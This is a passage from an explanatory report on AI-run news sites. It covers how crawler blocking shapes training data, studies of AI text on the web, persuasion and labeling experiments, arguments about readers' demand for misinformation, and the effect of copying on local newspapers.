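The choice of sources also depends on which sites let crawlers in. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but the large AI companies' crawlers generally do.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, drawn from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which judges outlets' accuracy and political bias. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot.

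Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, matters most for training data because so many developers use Common Crawl's archive. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites blocked it, compared with 3.1% of misinformation sites. In a hypothetical pool of 9,000 articles from reputable sites and 1,000 from misinformation sites, about 4,650 articles from reputable sites and 970 from misinformation sites would remain if articles were spread evenly across sites and CCBot obeyed every block. The misinformation sites' share would rise from 10% to 17%, even with no new false articles.

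The effect on training data is uncertain. Some sites refuse to send their pages to certain crawlers, regardless of the rules in their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the others refused. The robots.txt rules may therefore exaggerate the difference in access between the two groups. The researchers didn't examine any training sets, and a newspaper's older articles may already be in collections that developers made before the newspaper blocked their crawlers.

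The study didn't look at AI-run news sites as a separate group, and many of them publish bland rewrites rather than misinformation. But they cause the same problem in training data as in live search. If a local paper blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and a site that rewrites its articles doesn't, only the rewrites get into the training data. The block protects the paper's wording, but its facts still reach the model through the rewrites, and the paper gets no credit or payment.

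Newspapers have good reason to block crawlers that take their work for free, so asking them to lift the blocks isn't a fair solution. If AI developers paid newspapers for a licence, they would get the original articles and possibly the corrections.

### Remedies and a missing experiment

Developers can limit the damage by filtering more strictly, using human writing they collected before 2022, and paying for news. OpenAI, for example, licensed part of the Associated Press's archive in 2023. But a licence helps only if the publisher is reliable. Microsoft had one with BNN Breaking, though it was for showing articles on MSN rather than for training.

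Developers also generate their own training data, especially for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. A program can check a news report only against an independent record of what happened. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly the first stage of training, because the later stages rely on newly generated data or practice tasks.

Better filtering and larger collections are part of the reason why Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure unlikely.

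That forecast concerns a model's average error across all kinds of text, so it gives little reason to expect accuracy on individual news facts. A model can become much better at predicting text in general and still get the date of a swimming pool's closure wrong.

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of AI-written news on a model trained on it. Shumailov and colleagues used Wikipedia, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used children's stories, and Graf and colleagues planted their statements on general web pages. Researchers could get closer by training two identical small models on the same local news, adding machine rewrites of those articles to one model's training data, and then asking both about facts that only one reporter had covered, including some that the rewrites got wrong. A third model should receive an equal amount of extra human-written news, because any difference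 between the first two might come from the additional text rather than from its being machine-written.

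## What the sites do to public knowledge and trust

No published study appears to have measured how AI-run news sites, as a group, affect their readers. The possible effects are easier to study separately. Readers might believe false claims, such as a wrong closing date for Millbrook's swimming pool, or stop believing true ones, including the local paper's accurate report. Ten articles about the closure might all contain the same few facts. The local paper might also lose so much income that it sends nobody to the next council meeting.

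| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| People believe false things | People who happened to see a false article believe its claim more often than similar people who did not | A large number of visits to the article |
| People distrust true things | People who have seen such sites reject accurate reports more often than similar people who have not | A general fall in trust in the media |
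| Coverage becomes more alike | Reports on the same event contain fewer different facts and sources than before | Similar wording |
| Outlets do less original reporting | Papers whose stories are copied publish fewer reported stories than similar papers that are not copied | Falling traffic or closures with other causes |

### Six tests on the web in general

The broadest test covers all AI text, not just news. Dolezal and colleagues, who found AI writing on 35% of new pages, took 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They estimated the AI-written share of each month's text, measured six other properties, and checked whether those rose or fell with that share. They also asked American adults, about 300 for each statement, whether they believed such changes were happening.

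A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real one. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Suspected change | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI text | p-value | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer different ideas | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
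| More factual errors | Share of claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | A majority |
| Artificially cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Longer text that says less | How far a program could compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| One uniform style | Overlap between short sequences of letters | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

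Pages were more similar and more positive in months with more AI text, but the other four tests found no significant link. Public opinion hardly matched these results. The most widely held belief was that individual styles are disappearing, which the tests did not significantly support. They did significantly support the belief that there are fewer ideas, although it had some of the lowest agreement.

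The paper reports that 75.1% of people agreed about factual errors, 14.3% were neutral and 20.6% disagreed, which adds up to 110%. The first figure may be a misprint for 65.1%, but either way, most people agreed.

These opinions partly reflect how people feel about AI. Among those who agreed or disagreed with the statements, 91.3% of people with an unfavourable view of AI's effect on society agreed, compared with 71.1% of the others.

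### What the monthly samples can miss

AI text increased through most of the period, so anything else that increased would also correlate with it. For example, if the archive had gradually saved more company websites, its pages could have become more cheerful even without AI. Comparing AI-written pages with other pages avoids part of this problem. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. But businesses may use AI more than other site owners do, so a better test would compare pages on the same subject.

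The correlation for uniform style is not significant, but 33 months of data are too few to rule out a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for similar ideas.

The test of factual errors was weaker still. A language model picked out up to five claims per page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or about eight pages and 38 claims a month. If 5% of claims in human writing and 10% in AI writing were false, an increase in the AI share from zero to 35% would raise the overall error rate from 5% to 6.75%, which is less than one extra false claim a month in this sample. A sample this small could easily miss that increase, even though the AI text would be wrong twice as often as the human text.

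The researchers also counted a claim as an error only if reliable evidence contradicted it. If a model invented a remark by a Millbrook councillor, a checker would probably find nothing to confirm or contradict it and choose "not enough evidence". This method would therefore miss many invented local details, which are among the most likely errors on an AI-run news site.

A serious problem in news could barely change the error rate for the whole web, even if that rate were measured perfectly. If AI-run news sites supplied 1% of new pages and 25% of their claims were false, compared with 5% elsewhere, the overall rate would be 5.2%. The null result is therefore compatible with the hand check of newspapers, which found that articles a detector had labelled as AI-written were far more likely to contain errors.

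### Whether coverage becomes more alike

The similarity test has the opposite weakness, because a positive result for the web may not apply to news. Dolezal and colleagues compared pages on unrelated subjects. On a scale where 1 is identical meaning, pairs of AI-written pages averaged 0.070 and other pairs 0.053. AI-written pages could score higher merely because more of them are about, say, health or home repairs. The relevant question for news is whether reports on the same event contain different information.

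DC Weekly, the site in the Russian influence operation, seems to have become more varied after it began rewriting articles with AI. Wack and colleagues measured its range of topics with entropy, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics:

**entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)**

Each p is the share of an article that belongs to one topic. An article on a single topic scores zero, while one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, about 1.55 times as high, though the paper calls this "almost twice".

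This average is an awkward measure of a site's range. The researchers calculated entropy for each article separately, so a site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The increase means individual articles mixed more topics. The operators chose a wider range of sources after switching to AI, which is better evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

The subjects of the articles also changed. Another model scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The wars in Ukraine and Israel did not fully explain these increases. The operators may have wanted more such stories, or the software that scored potential source articles may have favoured them.

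*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) also reports that imitation by language models can make news text more varied. But text can become more varied without adding information. If ten sites each rewrite the same report on the pool, someone who reads all ten learns nothing beyond the original report, apart from any errors introduced in the rewriting. Researchers would measure variety of information better by counting the different facts and named sources across all reports on an event.

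### Persuasion in experiments

Wack and colleagues also tested whether DC Weekly's articles changed people's opinions. They chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the site switched to AI and ten from after, and showed them to American adults. The 880 people in the final sample rated how far they agreed with the article's main argument and how credible they found the website.

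Articles from both periods clearly raised agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and people found the site equally credible. So the operators could publish more than twice as much without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. However, participants were given the articles and asked about opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would find such a site or accept an invented fact.

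People also judge AI-written headlines much as they judge human-written ones. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, showed eight headlines about the war in Ukraine to about 27,000 people in 27 European countries, without saying who wrote them. Participants thought 47% of the AI-generated headlines and 44% of the human-written ones were mostly or completely real. The gap between real and fake headlines was larger, at 57% and 34%.

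Warning readers that AI can be wrong may not protect them from a particular article. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand lowered trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the false information significantly reduced that influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it.

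Rewriting might also make a false claim more believable by repeating it. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the concern that propagandists could use AI to repeat a message in different words.

### Whether demand limits the harm

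Experiments like these matter less if hardly anyone reads the articles. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown for this reason. They note that misinformation was already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small number of very active people consume most of it, because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. More supply would not give people more time to read, and it would increase consumption only if they wanted misinformation they could not already get.

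They reason similarly about quality, since AI can also improve reliable news, which people read far more than misinformation. They estimate that to shift the balance toward misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with many competing news outlets. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay make a similar case about voting.

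Traffic figures suggest that some AI-run news sites have few readers. The network behind the South Florida Standard had about 13 visitors per page, and many of the sites on the French list may have almost no readers. AI-written articles may also have stopped growing as a share of new writing. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite found that their share of new online articles had stayed near 50% for more than a year. One would expect this if extra articles no longer attracted enough readers to cover their costs.

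The plateau could also be a measurement error. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Graphite's earlier analysis used a detector called Surfer, which missed only 0.6% of articles written with GPT-4o. If Graphite kept using Surfer, though, it may be missing text from newer models, as DeGenTWeb's program did.

A stronger objection is that people can read misinformation without wanting any. Google Discover showed the false story about driving licences an estimated 41 million times, presumably mostly to people who wanted to know the real rules. Demand for ordinary news is enormous, and an AI-run news site can meet it with a false article as easily as with a true one. Simon and colleagues set aside mistakes that AI makes when no one intends to mislead. They expected publishers' controls to keep most such mistakes out of the news but said a failure to apply those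 controls would be a concern, and AI-run news sites by definition don't apply them.

Their essay also argues that reaching people costs more than producing misinformation. That argument was good when propagandists had to buy adverts or build a following, but it is weaker when Google Discover distributes an article for free. Google can still stop distributing a site's articles, as it did with nine French sites in November 2026.

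A false article can also do harm even if very few people read it. The Colorado food bank had to turn people away because an app listed the wrong opening times, and those people would hardly affect any national traffic figure. An AI assistant can repeat a claim from a page that almost nobody visits.

The demand argument is most convincing for political propaganda, where a false story competes with everything else partisans can read, and least convincing for practical information about pensions, licences or a local pool. To measure false beliefs directly, Google could survey a random sample of people who were shown the licence story in Discover and similar people who by chance had not seen it. The survey should include people who never opened the article, since the headline alone may mislead them.

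### Trust in accurate news

People may reject far more true stories than they accept false ones, because they see more true ones. If 95 of 100 headlines were true and readers judged them as Stefkovics and Gere's participants did, they would reject about 41 true headlines and accept about two false ones. The participants saw no outlet names, so readers probably do better in practice, but a general warning about AI could lead them to reject more true stories.

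In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. In one, they had to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs, and in the other, they had to say where real photographs had been taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88.4% of the location questions.

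The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in each outlet or platform by around 0.05, including trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet over the next three days, people who took the quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the comparison group. The extra visits faded within weeks, but after five months the share who still subscribed was about one percentage point higher than in the comparison group, and about a third fewer had cancelled.

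Readers can trust a newspaper slightly less and still rely on it more if they lose even more confidence in the alternatives. For example, a reader might think a newspaper gets 98 out of 100 stories right and an unknown site gets 90 right. After the quiz, those estimates might fall to 96 and 70, which would widen the newspaper's lead from 8 stories to 26.

This is encouraging for respected newspapers, but it is weak evidence about AI-run news sites. The quiz used images, and nobody had to read a machine-written story. About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and among those whose visits the researchers could track, the increase came from frequent readers, with no effect among occasional readers. A small local paper with few loyal readers might lose trust without gaining visits. The change in attitudes may not last, since a survey of a different sample in February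 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. One of the researchers works for the newspaper.

### What AI labels change

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made participants slightly less willing to believe or share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label that said the headline was false.

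The label seems to have had this effect because people assumed AI had chosen the subject and written everything. When the researchers explained that AI had only improved the wording or written a first draft, the effect disappeared. The assumption fits an AI-run news site but not a newspaper whose editors check AI drafts, so using the same label for both could unfairly damage the newspaper. A label such as "Written by AI and not checked by an editor" would be much more informative.

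Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Adding a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

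Labels may do even less to stop an article from changing opinions. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on public policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not significantly change this effect, people's ratings of the messages' accuracy or their willingness to share them. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result.

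Labels could even help sites that don't use them. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found that unlabelled images seemed slightly more authentic to people in Germany after they had seen labelled AI images, an effect about a fifth as large as that of the label itself. If text works the same way, an anonymous owner who ignores the EU's labelling rule would benefit a little from every publisher who obeys it. Readers can still use a label to learn how a publisher made an article, but it is a poor guide to whether the article is true.

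### Lost local reporting

The argument that AI-run news sites reduce local reporting has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Sites copy local reporting | Shown, for example by the articles that Nota took from 29 outlets |
| Some rewritten news reaches many readers | Shown by examples from Google News and Discover |
| Readers open a copy instead of the original | Likely, but nobody has measured how often |
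| The original outlet loses income as a result | Inferred, because income also falls for other reasons |
| The outlet then does less reporting | Inferred |

Small publishers have lost visitors. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* reports that their search traffic fell 60%, compared with 22% for large sites. Copying is only one possible cause.

As a rough estimate, a newspaper earning the assumed $5 per thousand views needs ten million views to pay a reporter $50,000 a year. If copies took a million views, it would lose $5,000, a tenth of that salary. Losing 80 subscribers who paid $5 a month would cost it another $4,800 a year. One copying site would therefore rarely force a paper to lay anyone off, but several could if the paper was already struggling.

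Comparing places with and without AI-run news sites would be misleading, because some of the sites start up in places that have already lost their reporters. Chesterfield, Virginia, and Ashland, Oregon, for example, had both lost their newspapers before the sites appeared.

The losses are easier to document where an owner converts existing outlets, as when Brown Brothers Media dismissed many of its writers. But the company's publications mainly covered lifestyle, technology and science, so the dismissals are weak evidence about coverage of council meetings.

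Researchers could test how copying affects reporting by following local newspapers from before it began and comparing them with similar newspapers that nobody copied. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) already combines publishers' daily traffic with data on their hiring. Researchers would need to add the date each newspaper's stories first appeared on a copying site and count the articles for which its reporters interviewed someone or attended an event.
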